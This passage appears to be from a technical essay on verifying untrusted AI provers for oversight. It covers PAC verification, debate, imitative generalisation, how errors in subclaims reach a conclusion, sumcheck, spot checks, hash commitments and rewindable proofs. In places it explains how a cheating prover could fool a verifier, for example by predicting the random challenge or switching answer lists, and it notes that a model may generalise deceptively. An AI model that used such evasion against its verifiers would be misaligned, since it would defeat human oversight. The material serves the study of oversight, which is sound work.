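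Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to a class with d cutoffs, each for its own range of readings. The seller describes d pairs of groups, and the buyer tests the whole description as a distribution. This takes on the order of √d samples, or about 100 for d = 10,000, while learning takes on the order of d. Their original guarantee allowed a loss of up to twice the best loss plus ε. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) removes the factor of two.

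The verifier can rarely save more samples than this. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that for every class the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, describe a verifier that needs fewer when each case has one fixed label and the prover has unlimited computing power. The earlier bound applies to a setting where identical cases can have different labels, as when two patients with the same reading have different outcomes.

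For some classes of models, checking takes about as many samples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every model assigns the label 0 to exactly half of the possible cases, and then suppose that the correct label is always 1. Every 0 is then an error, so the best model is the one whose zeros fall on the rarest cases. To confirm that a model is close to the best, the buyer has to find out which cases are rare, and this takes about that many samples.

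A prover can also replace data that is harder to get. Some learning methods need labels for cases the learner chooses, but a buyer may have only random labelled cases. In another protocol from the same paper, the buyer asks the seller to label chosen cases and mixes in some whose labels it already knows. A seller who lies often will probably mislabel at least one of those.

These protocols require the seller to be online for each buyer. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026), the seller instead publishes one certificate that anyone can check on their own data. The paper considers training methods that make k statistical queries in sequence, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Answering them all from the same data risks fitting chance patterns in it, and the best known methods need a number of samples that grows roughly with √k.

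The certificate lists the answers to all the method's questions about the data. A buyer who reruns the method with these answers learns every question before collecting any data, so one fresh sample can check them all. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each answer is a proportion, Hoeffding's bound shows that 87,522 data points are enough to estimate a million of them to within 0.01, with 95% confidence that every estimate is that accurate. This is less than five times the number needed for a single proportion. The buyer saves data, but the rerun takes about as long as the original method.

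All of these schemes need some samples that the verifier trusts, because a seller who also supplies the test cases can choose ones that suit the model. The guarantees are also approximate, because a protocol that rejects claims far from the truth may accept one that is slightly false. If neighbouring numbers made up only one draw in a million, the coin-toss protocol with 119 samples would almost certainly miss them. Even a correct proof that a model is close to the best in its class doesn't show that any model in the class is good.

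Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using PAC verification to check some kinds of scientific study with less new data than a full replication, though they don't expect it to solve most of the problems behind failed replications.

### Two ways of knowing

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or computation. The other is to learn from data and generalise, as when a radiologist recognises a tumour after seeing thousands of scans. Debate is designed to check the first kind of knowledge.

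They had hoped it would also reach much of the second kind, as long as some argument existed, however long, in which a person could follow each step. Their experiments with human debaters made them less optimistic, partly because a long argument can contain an error that neither side can locate. They also think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend in an argument that a layperson can check. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked well in the past, and that experience is hard to write down as a series of steps.

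PAC verification can check this second kind of knowledge when someone can obtain correct answers for a random sample. A hospital can compare a model's readings of scans with biopsy results, without knowing how the model reads them. The difficult questions are those nobody has correct answers to, such as what a new policy will do over thirty years. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, points out that people can train a model only on questions they can answer. A model may do well on all of these and still generalise badly, or deceptively, to the rest.

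### Imitative generalisation

Paul Christiano proposes addressing this problem by having people do the generalising, with help from what a model has found in the data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces the proposal to his view that neural networks start from the "wrong universal prior". When several patterns fit the data, a network may prefer one that people would consider implausible.

The method searches for a hypothesis z, written so that people can read it, with the highest score:

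score(z) = log prior(z) + the sum of log P(y | x, z) over the labelled examples

The prior comes from people's judgement of z. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who relies on z would give the correct answer y to question x. People can't rate every candidate z, so models learn to predict the human judgements during the search. Once the search has found a good z, people use it to answer new questions, and another model learns to imitate their answers.

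Suppose we have 100 labelled chest scans from two hospitals (the numbers are invented). The rule "pneumonia if the scan has a mark in the corner" is right on 96 of them, because the hospital that prints the mark gets sicker patients. The rule "pneumonia if the lungs have cloudy patches" is right on 94. If people assign 95% probability to whatever each rule predicts, the labels are 19², or 361, times as probable under the corner-mark rule. The cloudy-patch rule still comes out ahead if people considered it a thousand times more plausible beforehand. An ordinary network trained on the same scans might rely on the mark and then fail at a third hospital that doesn't print one.

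With 1,000 scans and the same error rates, the data would favour the mark by 19^20 to 1, which no reasonable prior could outweigh. A fuller hypothesis, that cloudy patches indicate pneumonia and that one hospital both marks its scans and treats sicker patients, could still beat both rules. Someone who relied on it would know to ignore missing marks at the third hospital.

In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions from z, so whatever makes the predictions accurate has to be in z or in what people already know. A simpler method would train a model to make predictions and explain them, and penalise explanations that look suspicious, but nothing would force the model to base its predictions on its explanations.

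It is harder to see where the prior would come from. People are bad at judging how plausible even simple statements are, and a useful z might contain a huge number of them. Rating each statement separately isn't enough, because statements can be plausible alone but implausible together, as with "the scanner was broken all March" and "the March scans are the sharpest of the year". AI assistants could help with the rating, and people may only need to judge whether a change makes z more or less plausible. It is unclear how well either approach would work, and Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

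Later discussion has focused on how much z would leave out. Geoffrey Irving raised such problems in the post "Learning the smooth prior", which *Notes on Learning the Prior* aims to explain. In a comment on those notes, he described two ways the approach might still be safe. Probabilities computed under a simplifying assumption about how claims interact might be accurate enough that any errors stay within the safety margins. Or researchers might find a way to extract a model's knowledge, and then allow the model to act only on knowledge that people can read.

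The method's reliance on human priors seems to be its most serious weakness. Labelled data can correct a bad prior about chest scans, but the method is meant for questions without labels, where a mistake in the prior may go unnoticed.

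## How errors in subclaims reach the main claim

How much confidence a checker should have in the main claim depends on the confidence bound for each leaf, the aggregation rule, and whether the leaves tend to fail together.

Errors in subclaims reach the main claim most easily under an AND rule, which requires every subclaim to be true. If an argument has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the errors always occurred together, the chance would be 99%. If no two ever occurred together, it would be zero, because the hundred 1% chances of error would add up to 100%.

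This worst case occurs in a lottery that Henry Kyburg first described and Makinson (2012) discusses in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*. The lottery has a million tickets and one prize. For each ticket, the claim "this ticket will not win" has a probability of 99.9999%, but the claim "no ticket will win" is certainly false.

The union bound covers all these cases: the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the sum can only overcount, as when it counts a case with two errors twice. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty. In their terms, the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties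 of its premises. If the argument needs every premise and the premises are consistent, no smaller upper bound is possible without further assumptions.

A conclusion from three or four fairly safe premises is usually fairly safe too, but one that needs 100 premises, each with an uncertainty of 1%, has no guarantee at all.

### Error budgets

We can also use the union bound in reverse, by choosing an acceptable total error δ and dividing it among the leaves. To be 95% sure that all 100 steps are correct, we could allow each an error probability of 0.0005. Assuming independence would raise this limit only to 0.000513, so the assumption is hardly worth making here.

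When a checker can sample, dividing δ among more leaves raises the sample size per leaf only slowly. Suppose a claim has 20 leaves, each a proportion to estimate within 0.05, and we want 95% confidence in all of them together. Each leaf gets δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Hoeffding's sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so it rises from 738 per leaf at δ = 0.05 to ln(800)/0.005, or about 1,337. With 1,000 leaves, it would be 2,120 per leaf.

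Dividing a margin of error requires far more samples. If the main claim is about the sum of the 20 proportions, and the sum must be right to within 0.05, a margin of 0.0025 for each leaf guarantees this but requires 534,769 samples per leaf. If the samples are independent, 14,756 per leaf are enough, because their errors partly cancel.

Repeated sampling can't reduce the error on some leaves. An expert who is 97% reliable on whether the nurses knew who had the drug won't become 99.75% reliable by answering again. A checker can allocate 0.03 of the 0.05 error budget to that judgement and divide the other 0.02 among the remaining 19 leaves, which then need 1,510 samples each instead of 1,337. Two such judgements would need 0.06, which exceeds the budget.

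### The preface paradox

Long books raise the same problem for belief. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, noticed that R. L. Wilder, in the preface to a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, took the blame for the errors "to be found herein". An author in this position believes each statement in the book, but also has good reason to believe that at least one is false, because readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books. Each of these beliefs seems rational, but they can't all be true.

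If a book makes 1,000 statements, each true with probability 99.9%, and the errors are independent, the chance that it contains no error is about 37%. Its author should therefore be nearly certain of each statement but also expect at least one error in the book.

In 1965, Makinson tentatively concluded that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole collection isn't, so the author ought to change something. By 2012 he was more tolerant of the inconsistency. An author could delete the admission that the book contains errors, which would be overconfident, or delete statements until the rest were safe, which would leave very little of the book. Rechecking everything is the best course, but only until the effort outweighs the gain. After that, Makinson thinks it reasonable to keep the inconsistent beliefs if the conflict involves a large number of them. He compares combining beliefs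 with AND to compressing a digital image, because each use may lose some quality. People should therefore start with very reliable beliefs and not combine too many.

Another reply is that someone who publishes a long book asserts only that the vast majority of its statements are true. This replaces AND with a weaker rule. In the book of 1,000 statements, the chance that more than ten are false is about one in 100 million. The reply suits an encyclopedia, whose entries mostly stand alone. It doesn't help with a proof, or when a reader builds an argument on 50 of the book's statements at once.

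### Conclusions that can survive some errors

Adams and Levine (1975) studied such forgiving conclusions using the example of a telephone survey. Suppose 1,000 people say they are Democrats, and each report has a 2% chance of being false. Without assuming independence, we have no guarantee that all 1,000 are Democrats. But the claim that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 20%. On average 20 reports are false, so by Markov's inequality the chance that 100 or more are false is at most 20/100.

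The conclusion's uncertainty would be 20% if there were a one in five chance that 100 randomly chosen people all gave false answers. If their errors were independent, it would be less than one in 10^36. Adams and Levine use gaps like this to show how much an argument relies on independence, which is itself an empirical assumption. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if its logic is valid but its conclusion is probable only when the errors are independent.

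Fractional block sensitivity extends this kind of calculation to any aggregation rule. It comes from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. Suppose a rule f turns the answers z₁, …, z_q to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing all the answers in it changes the result of f. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the solution to a linear program, which maximises or minimises a sum under linear constraints:

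- Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B ≥ 0.
- For each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i must add up to at most 1: Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1.
- ρ is the largest possible total weight, Σ_B w_B.

Every linear program has a dual, which here puts the weights on subclaims instead of blocks:

- Give each subclaim i a weight t_i ≥ 0.
- In every sensitive block B, the weights must add up to at least 1: Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1.
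- ρ is the smallest possible total weight, Σ_i t_i.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first as packing blocks together without overloading any subclaim, and the second as hitting every block. A standard theorem shows that the two totals are equal. Finding weights of both kinds with the same total is therefore enough to prove a value of ρ.

Here are three cases with 99 subclaims:

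- **AND, all 99 claimed true.** Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, since reversing it changes the result. A weight of 1 for each of these blocks, or for each subclaim, gives ρ = 99.
- **Majority, 66 claimed true.** As in the earlier example of 99 papers, removing the majority means reversing at least 17 of the 66. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the other 33 nothing, makes every sensitive block weigh at least 1. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. On the packing side, we spread weight evenly over all blocks of 17 among the 66, until each subclaim carries a load of 1. Each block loads 17 subclaims, so the total is again 66/17.
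- **Majority, 50 claimed true.** Reversing any one of the 50 removes the majority, so ρ = 50.

The answers to the subclaims matter as much as the rule that combines them. If someone claims that one of the 99 subclaims under AND is false, only reversing that answer can change the result, so ρ = 1. One check can therefore confirm a counterexample, while confirming that all the subclaims are true may take 99.

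The dual weights are also used elsewhere in mathematics, where they are called fractional certificates. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) extends them from yes-or-no functions to real-valued functions.

### Which subclaim to check

As Li and colleagues point out, the dual solution also gives a sampling rule, under which the checker picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ. If the answer to the main claim is wrong, correcting all the wrong subclaims would change it, so together they form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. The checker therefore picks a wrong subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which ones are wrong.

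When 66 of 99 papers are said to support a conclusion, a reviewer can test the claim of majority support by checking one of the 66 at random and ignoring the other 33. If fewer than half of the 99 actually support the conclusion, at least 17 of the 66 do not, so one check finds an error with a probability of at least 17/66, or about 26%. Checking ten different papers from the 66 finds at least one error with a probability of at least 96%.

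The weights also limit how uncertain the main claim can be. If each subclaim has an uncertainty of at most u, the main claim has an uncertainty of at most ρu. This follows from Markov's inequality, because the weights of the wrong subclaims add up to at most ρu on average, and to at least 1 whenever the main answer is wrong. Adams and Levine used essentially the same linear program decades before anyone applied it to AI oversight. Their 20% figure for the survey comes from ρ = 10 and u = 2%. The union bound for AND is the case where ρ equals the number of subclaims.

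| Rule and answers | Fewest errors that can change the result | ρ | Subclaims to check for a 95% chance of finding an error | Greatest uncertainty if each subclaim has 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND, 99 true | 1 | 99 | 95 | 99% |
| Majority, 66 true | 17 | 3.9 | 10 | 3.9% |
| Majority, 50 true | 1 | 50 | 48 | 50% |

The best weights are often unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives an example with four premises, p, q, r and s, with uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The conclusion needs p and at least one of q and r, and doesn't need s. Adding all four uncertainties gives a limit of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty, and leaving out s lowers it to 5/11. Since either q or r can be false without affecting the conclusion as long as the other is true, each needs a weight of only 1/2, which lowers the limit to 3/11. A checker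 using these weights would pick p half the time, q and r a quarter of the time each, and s never.

In a tree with several levels, the sensitivities of the levels multiply. If every split in a tree of depth 3 is a vote among 99 subclaims, with 66 on the winning side, the sensitivity ρ of the whole tree is (66/17)³, or about 59, although the tree has 970,299 leaves. An uncertainty of 0.1% in each leaf then becomes at most 5.9% at the root. If every split were an AND, there would be no guarantee about the root at the same leaf uncertainty.

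### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues require a simpler condition, robustness. A computation is ε-robust if any fraction of its ℓ oracle answers up to ε can change without affecting the output. In that case, ρ is at most 1/ε. Changing the output takes more than εℓ wrong answers, so if every answer gets a weight of 1/(εℓ), every sensitive block weighs more than 1, and the total weight is ℓ/(εℓ) = 1/ε. For example, if a result stays the same when any 1% of the answers are wrong, ρ is at most 100, however many answers there are.

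The definition needs care when later questions depend on earlier answers. If a reviewer wrongly classifies a study as a randomised trial, all the follow-up questions about that study will be different. Chen and colleagues count the misclassification as one mistake, work out the later questions from the wrong answer, and count any further mistakes in answering those. An ε-robust computation must give the right output despite these knock-on effects.

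Robustness treats all answers alike, so it can overstate the checker's work. In the vote where 66 of 99 subclaims are on the winning side, the result survives any 16 changes, so ε = 16/99 and ρ is at most 6.2. The true value of ρ is 3.9, because a checker can ignore the 33 subclaims on the losing side.

A conclusion can have a low ρ and still be fragile. Suppose a review weights trials by size, and one huge trial has 60% of the total weight. That trial alone determines the result, so an error in it can overturn the conclusion. The review is as reliable as that trial, however many small trials it includes. But ρ is only 1, because the checker knows exactly where to look.

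### Proofs and evidence

A formal proof is about as sensitive to errors in its steps as an argument can be. If no step is superfluous, its sensitivity ρ equals the number of steps, which runs to millions for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof can still be reliable because a proof-checking kernel can check every step, leaving almost no doubt about any of them. Good empirical evidence is less sensitive to individual errors. Each study may have a 5% or 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion can survive several bad studies. The risk to the main claim depends on the product of ρ and the doubt about each step, u, and this product can be small because either factor is small.

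Errors in subclaims are a concern when an argument has many essential steps and each is a judgement. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise subclaims. They give the example of a reviewer judging a large change to a program. Finding bugs by reading the code is hard, so the reviewer asks for tests. Each test may be unconvincing on its own, but good coverage can make it likely that the program works, even if the reviewer doubts some of the tests.

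A correct argument can fail this standard if it is sensitive and there is no practical way to make it less so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their method will reject such arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

Nearly all the benefit of a second argument for the same conclusion depends on its errors being independent of those in the first. Suppose a theorem has two informal proofs, each with 99 steps and each sufficient on its own. Overturning the theorem now takes an error in both, but ρ is still 99, because pairing step 1 of the first proof with step 1 of the second, step 2 with step 2, and so on gives 99 sensitive blocks with no overlap. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the guaranteed limit on the chance that both proofs fail is 9.9%, the same as for one proof. If the errors are independent, that chance is only 0.9%.

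### Errors that come together

Redundancy depends heavily on errors being independent. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if there is a one in six chance that three of the five, chosen at random, are wrong together, and otherwise all five are right, each person is still wrong 10% of the time, while the majority is wrong 16.7% of the time.

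That pattern is contrived, but one of Adams and Levine's results has a natural interpretation. In an invented example, an examiner wants to show that 20 letters all have the same writer, and each comparison of two letters has an uncertainty of 1%. Comparing each letter with the next takes 19 comparisons, and the union bound limits the total uncertainty to 19%. Making all 190 possible comparisons lowers the limit only to 10%, even though at least 19 comparisons would have to be wrong together, because one skilful forgery could make all 19 comparisons that involve it wrong. If there is a 10% chance that one of the 20 letters is such a forgery, and each letter is equally likely to be the one, then each comparison has a 1% chance of being wrong and the main claim has a 10% chance.

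Studies can share a flaw in the same way. Suppose several trials test whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and each has a 20% chance of producing the wrong result. In the first case, the errors are independent. In the second, all the trials use the same model of cuff, which may read too low in patients with a slow pulse, and the drug slows the pulse. There is a 10% chance that the cuff has this fault, which would make every trial wrong. If the cuff is sound, each trial has an independent one in nine chance of being wrong, so each trial's overall chance of error is still 20%.

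| Number of trials | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared cuff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 99 | less than one in a billion | 10.0% |

The first trial is equally reliable in both versions, so one trial isn't enough to tell them apart. With a shared cuff, the uncertainty never falls below 10%, no matter how many trials there are.

Random checks find a shared flaw easily if the check can detect it. If every trial is wrong because of the cuff, a checker who remeasures the patients in any one trial with a better instrument will notice, but one who uses the same cuff will get the same wrong reading. The 1/ρ guarantee assumes that the final check of a subclaim gives the right answer, so it doesn't cover checks that repeat the error. Several copies of one AI model acting as judges may also repeat each other's errors.

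One remedy is to give the shared assumption its own leaf, so the claim becomes "the cuff is accurate on this drug, AND most of the trials are otherwise sound". With 66 of 99 trials in favour, ρ rises from 3.9 to 4.9, and the dual weights assign about one check in five to the cuff. If comparing the cuff with a reference gauge on slow-pulsed patients reduced the chance of a fault from 10% to 1%, the uncertainty of the main claim would also drop to about 1%, whereas another 900 trials with the same cuff would leave it at 10%. This only works for shared assumptions that someone has thought of, which is one reason to prefer studies that use different instruments and methods.

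## Random spot checks of a single untrusted prover

In the drug trials, chance came from differences between patients and the possibility that the cuffs shared a fault. A verifier can also deliberately add chance to a check by asking the prover randomly chosen questions. This lets the verifier check some very long calculations with little computation, even though the calculations themselves involve no uncertainty.

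### A sum checked with two random numbers

The best-known method of this kind is the sumcheck protocol, from the early 1990s. Take the formula g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3. A prover claims that the values of g add up to 16 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. The claim is true because the four values are 3, 3, 4 and 6. But suppose the verifier has time to compute only one value of g.

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that only remainders after division by 97 matter (100 counts as 3). The protocol has five steps:

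1. The prover adds up the values over y, leaves x as an unknown X, and sends the result, 4X + 6.
2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 6 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 16.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 20, and sends it. Since 4 × 20 + 6 = 86, the prover now has to show that g(20, 0) + g(20, 1) = 86.
4. The prover sends g(20, Y), which is 40Y + 23. The verifier puts in Y = 0 and Y = 1, gets 23 and 63, and confirms that they add up to 86.
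5. The verifier picks a second random number, say 50. The prover's last message gives 40 × 50 + 23 = 2,023, or 83 modulo 97. The verifier works out g(20, 50) directly, also gets 83, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 17. It can't send the true line, 4X + 6, because 6 and 10 don't add up to 17, but it could send 5X + 6, which gives 6 and 11. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover can answer truthfully from then on, and the verifier will accept the false sum. If the verifier picks 20, the prover has to defend another false claim, that g(20, 0) + g(20, 1) is 9 when it is really 86. To do that, it must send a second false line, which again agrees with the true one at one point at most. In each round, the verifier has at most a 1/97 chance of picking a point where the false line agrees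 with the true one, so by the union bound it accepts the false sum with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%.

MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) gives mk/p as the general bound on the probability that a run accepts a false claim. Here the formula has m variables, none raised to a power above k, and arithmetic is modulo a prime p. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on a machine-checked proof that sumcheck is sound, so the limit on how often a run goes wrong is itself a formal theorem.

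The verifier must pick each number after seeing the prover's message. A prover who knew that the first number would be 20 could falsely claim 17 and send 96X + 9. Modulo 97, this polynomial equals 9 at X = 0 and 8 at X = 1, which add up to 17, and it equals 86, the true value, at X = 20. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol.

Sumcheck resembles the halving procedure for counting primes, but nobody has to point out the wrong half. The values at X = 0 and X = 1 are the totals for two halves of the sum. A checker who picks one of these halves at random may well pick the correct one and miss the error. Setting X = 20 instead gives −19 times the first total plus 20 times the second. If either total is wrong, the result is correct for at most one of the 97 possible values of X. With 20 variables, the sum has 1,048,576 terms, but the verifier evaluates the formula only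 once. If no variable is squared and p is a prime close to 2^61, the probability that a false claim passes is less than one in 10^17.

### Chance that the verifier controls

A verifier who finds 2/97 too high can use a larger prime or repeat the protocol with fresh random numbers. Each repetition multiplies the bound by 2/97, so the chance that a false claim passes all five of five runs is less than 1 in 250 million.

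In the drug trials, by contrast, halving the margin of error took four times as many patients, and a shared fault in the cuffs kept the uncertainty at 10% however many trials there were. In sumcheck, the only source of error is the verifier's own random choices, so repeated runs are guaranteed to be independent and can make the error as small as desired. The bound also holds however powerful the prover is. Lecture notes from Georgetown University stress that an interactive proof must be sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

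The verifier also needs randomness. According to the same notes, interactive proofs without it can establish only what an ordinary written proof can. If the prover can predict every question, it can write out the entire conversation in advance, and the verifier can check that text instead of asking questions.

A verifier who can ask a single prover random questions can check much more than one who can't use randomness. We can translate logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, "not x" with 1 − x, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right answers whenever x and y are 0 (false) or 1 (true), and they also have values for all other numbers. Adi Shamir used this translation to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE. By this theorem, a verifier with a modest amount of time can question a single prover to check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount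 of memory, however long the computer would take. ("Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) One such claim is that the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A written strategy would have to cover every possible sequence of replies, which could take more pages than anyone could read.

Shamir's prover may need exponentially more time than the computation. MIT presents a later protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum as the practical alternative. This protocol applies sumcheck to a circuit layer by layer, so the prover's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The verifier's work depends mostly on the length of the input and the number of layers.

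The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, also from the 1990s, does something similar for written proofs. Anyone who has an ordinary formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen letters. The verifier reads the same number of letters however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement with, say, 99% probability.

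A single bad line in a million can invalidate a proof, and a verifier who read a few random lines of the original would almost certainly miss it. The rewritten form uses an error-correcting code, which spreads the content of each line over the whole text. Any purported proof of a false statement then has faults in a large share of the places where the verifier might look.

### Why a human judge breaks the method

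Sumcheck ends with the verifier computing g(20, 50), although the original sum used only 0 and 1 as inputs. This step works because g is a formula, and it would fail if g were a person's judgement, which has no value at that point.

Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the prover claims that a lawyer would approve three of them. Let f(x, y) be 1 if the lawyer approves clause xy and 0 otherwise. Sumcheck would end with a question about clause (20, 50), which doesn't exist. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend f to such points:

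f(20, 50) = 931 f(0, 0) − 950 f(0, 1) − 980 f(1, 0) + 1,000 f(1, 1)

This formula uses every clause, so the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about all four to work it out. With a million clauses, the verifier would need a million answers, and the prover would be no help.

This is why IP = PSPACE fails to relativise, meaning that it need not hold when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of UK AISI drew from this the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The verifiers in that setting are people, and we can ask them questions but can't represent them as polynomials.

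They offered it only as a heuristic. Someone may find a useful exception, and stronger methods are available when a program rather than a person does the verifying. Relativising isn't sufficient either, because an oracle can represent what people can judge but not the limits of what an AI model can work out. Debate recovers the lost power by adding a second, competing prover.

With a single prover, no cleverer protocol can work for every computation. Suppose the answers to a million yes-or-no questions follow no pattern, and the computation outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. A prover can reverse the output by lying about one answer, and the verifier can expose the lie only by asking the oracle that exact question. A verifier who asks half the questions will miss the lie half the time. Guan and colleagues add that the impossibility remains even if the protocol only has to resist cheating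 provers with limited computing power, so cryptography can't remove it.

### How many spot checks are enough

Chen and colleagues (July 2026) avoid the impossibility by considering only robust computations, which can tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers from the oracle.

The prover lists every oracle query in the computation, with its answer. The verifier picks entries at random and repeats those queries to check the answers. Suppose the output can be false only if more than 1% of the answers are wrong. Then, if the output is false, each check has a probability of less than 0.99 of missing a wrong answer. Since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01, 459 checks catch at least one wrong answer with more than 99% probability, whether the list has a hundred thousand entries or a billion.

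| Wrong answers needed for a false output | Checks to catch one with 99% probability | Checks to miss less than once in 2^40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| more than 10% | 44 | 264 |
| more than 1% | 459 | 2,759 |
| more than 0.1% | 4,603 | 27,713 |

This is the same calculation as the rule of three for side effects that nobody has seen. The researchers in that example had to assume that their patients were a random sample, but the verifier can ensure that its sample is random because it draws from a finite list using its own coin flips. Lowering the risk from one in 100 to one in a trillion takes only about six times as many checks.

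The spot checks leave two gaps. The answers on the list might not lead to the claimed output, and the prover might change the list after learning which entries the verifier will check. The first gap is easier to close. Once the answers are listed, computing the output from them is an ordinary calculation without an oracle, so the algebraic methods work again. The second is harder because the list is too long for the verifier to read and store.

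### Checksums, hashes and polynomials

Chen and colleagues begin with computations whose questions to the oracle depend only on the input, as when a program asks a lawyer about each clause of a contract in turn. They use an "interactive proof of proximity", in which the verifier looks at a few entries of a long list and rejects any list that is far from every acceptable one. The prover supplies those entries and may lie about them, so the verifier checks each answer with the oracle and uses a separate interactive proof to check that each question is the one the computation would have asked.

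But later questions often depend on earlier answers. A reviewer who classifies a study as a randomised trial will ask how the researchers assigned the patients, and one who classifies it as a survey will ask something else. The verifier would need the earlier answers to know whether a follow-up question is the right one, and it hasn't read them. A proof of proximity shows only that some list of answers close to the true one would lead to that question. Since many lists are close to the true one, a cheating prover could rely on a different list each time.

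The solution is to make the prover start by sending a checksum for each level of questions. A checksum is a short summary of a list, designed here so that no two lists close to the true one have the same checksum.

In the simplest case, "close" means at most one wrong entry. The prover sends two numbers, the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position in the list. Two distinct close lists differ in at most two places. If their plain sums match, they must differ in exactly two places, by amounts that cancel out. Their weighted sums then don't match, because the positions are different. So at most one close list fits both numbers, and the prover can't switch to another.

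In general, the checksum needs two numbers for each error it allows for. A million oracle calls with a tolerance of 1% would require 20,000 numbers for each level of questions. The protocol saves a great deal of human judgement, but the amount the verifier must read still grows in proportion to the computation.

A second protocol removes most of the reading with a hash tree. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and the method relies on the assumption that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The prover hashes the entries, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until one is left, and sends that one to the verifier. It can later reveal any entry with a short proof that the entry belongs to the fingerprinted list. The verifier checks 2/ε random entries, where ε is the tolerated fraction of wrong answers. For a tolerance of 1%, that is 200 entries. If the fraction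 of wrong answers exceeds the tolerance, the chance that the checks find none of them is at most about 14%, and repeating the checks lowers it.

This version is secure only against provers that can't break the hash function. Guan and colleagues consider such assumptions a questionable basis for overseeing AI, because AI systems are getting better at breaking them. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time. Cryptographers then used the refutation to find a faster attack on the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Neither result directly concerns hash functions, but few people expected either.

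When the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, Chen and colleagues don't need robustness, and one oracle query is enough. The prover commits to a polynomial G that passes through all its questions and a polynomial F that passes through all the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, queries the oracle at G(u), and checks that the answer is F(u). If even one of the prover's answers is wrong, F differs from the polynomial that gives the oracle's answer at G(u), and two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 20 and 2^128 possible values of u, a wrong list of answers passes this check with probability below 2^−103, unless the prover breaks the cryptography.

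A database can serve as such an oracle because its entries can be extended to a low-degree polynomial in a standard way, as with the four clauses. However, someone the verifier trusts has to answer queries about the extended version. Chen and colleagues see this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A lawyer still can't answer a query about (20, 50), because that point doesn't correspond to an actual clause.

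### Returning the model to a saved state

Earlier protocols treat the prover as an outside party, such as a company on the other end of a network. An AI model may instead run on the verifier's own computers, where the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues (October 2026) call a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof.

If the verifier asked the model for one entry after another, a cheating model could choose its second answer to fit the first question and answer. To prevent this, the verifier saves the model's state when its list should be final, and restores that state before each new question. Each answer can then depend only on the saved state and the current question, so every possible question has exactly one answer. Together, these answers make up a fixed list, even if the model never wrote one down.

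If a dishonest prover answered every spot check truthfully, its fixed list would be true, and the verifier's algebraic checks would show that the list doesn't lead to the false output. The honest prover also encodes its list and every intermediate value of the calculation in an error-correcting code, so the verifier can run those checks by reading a few places in the encoding, as in the PCP theorem.

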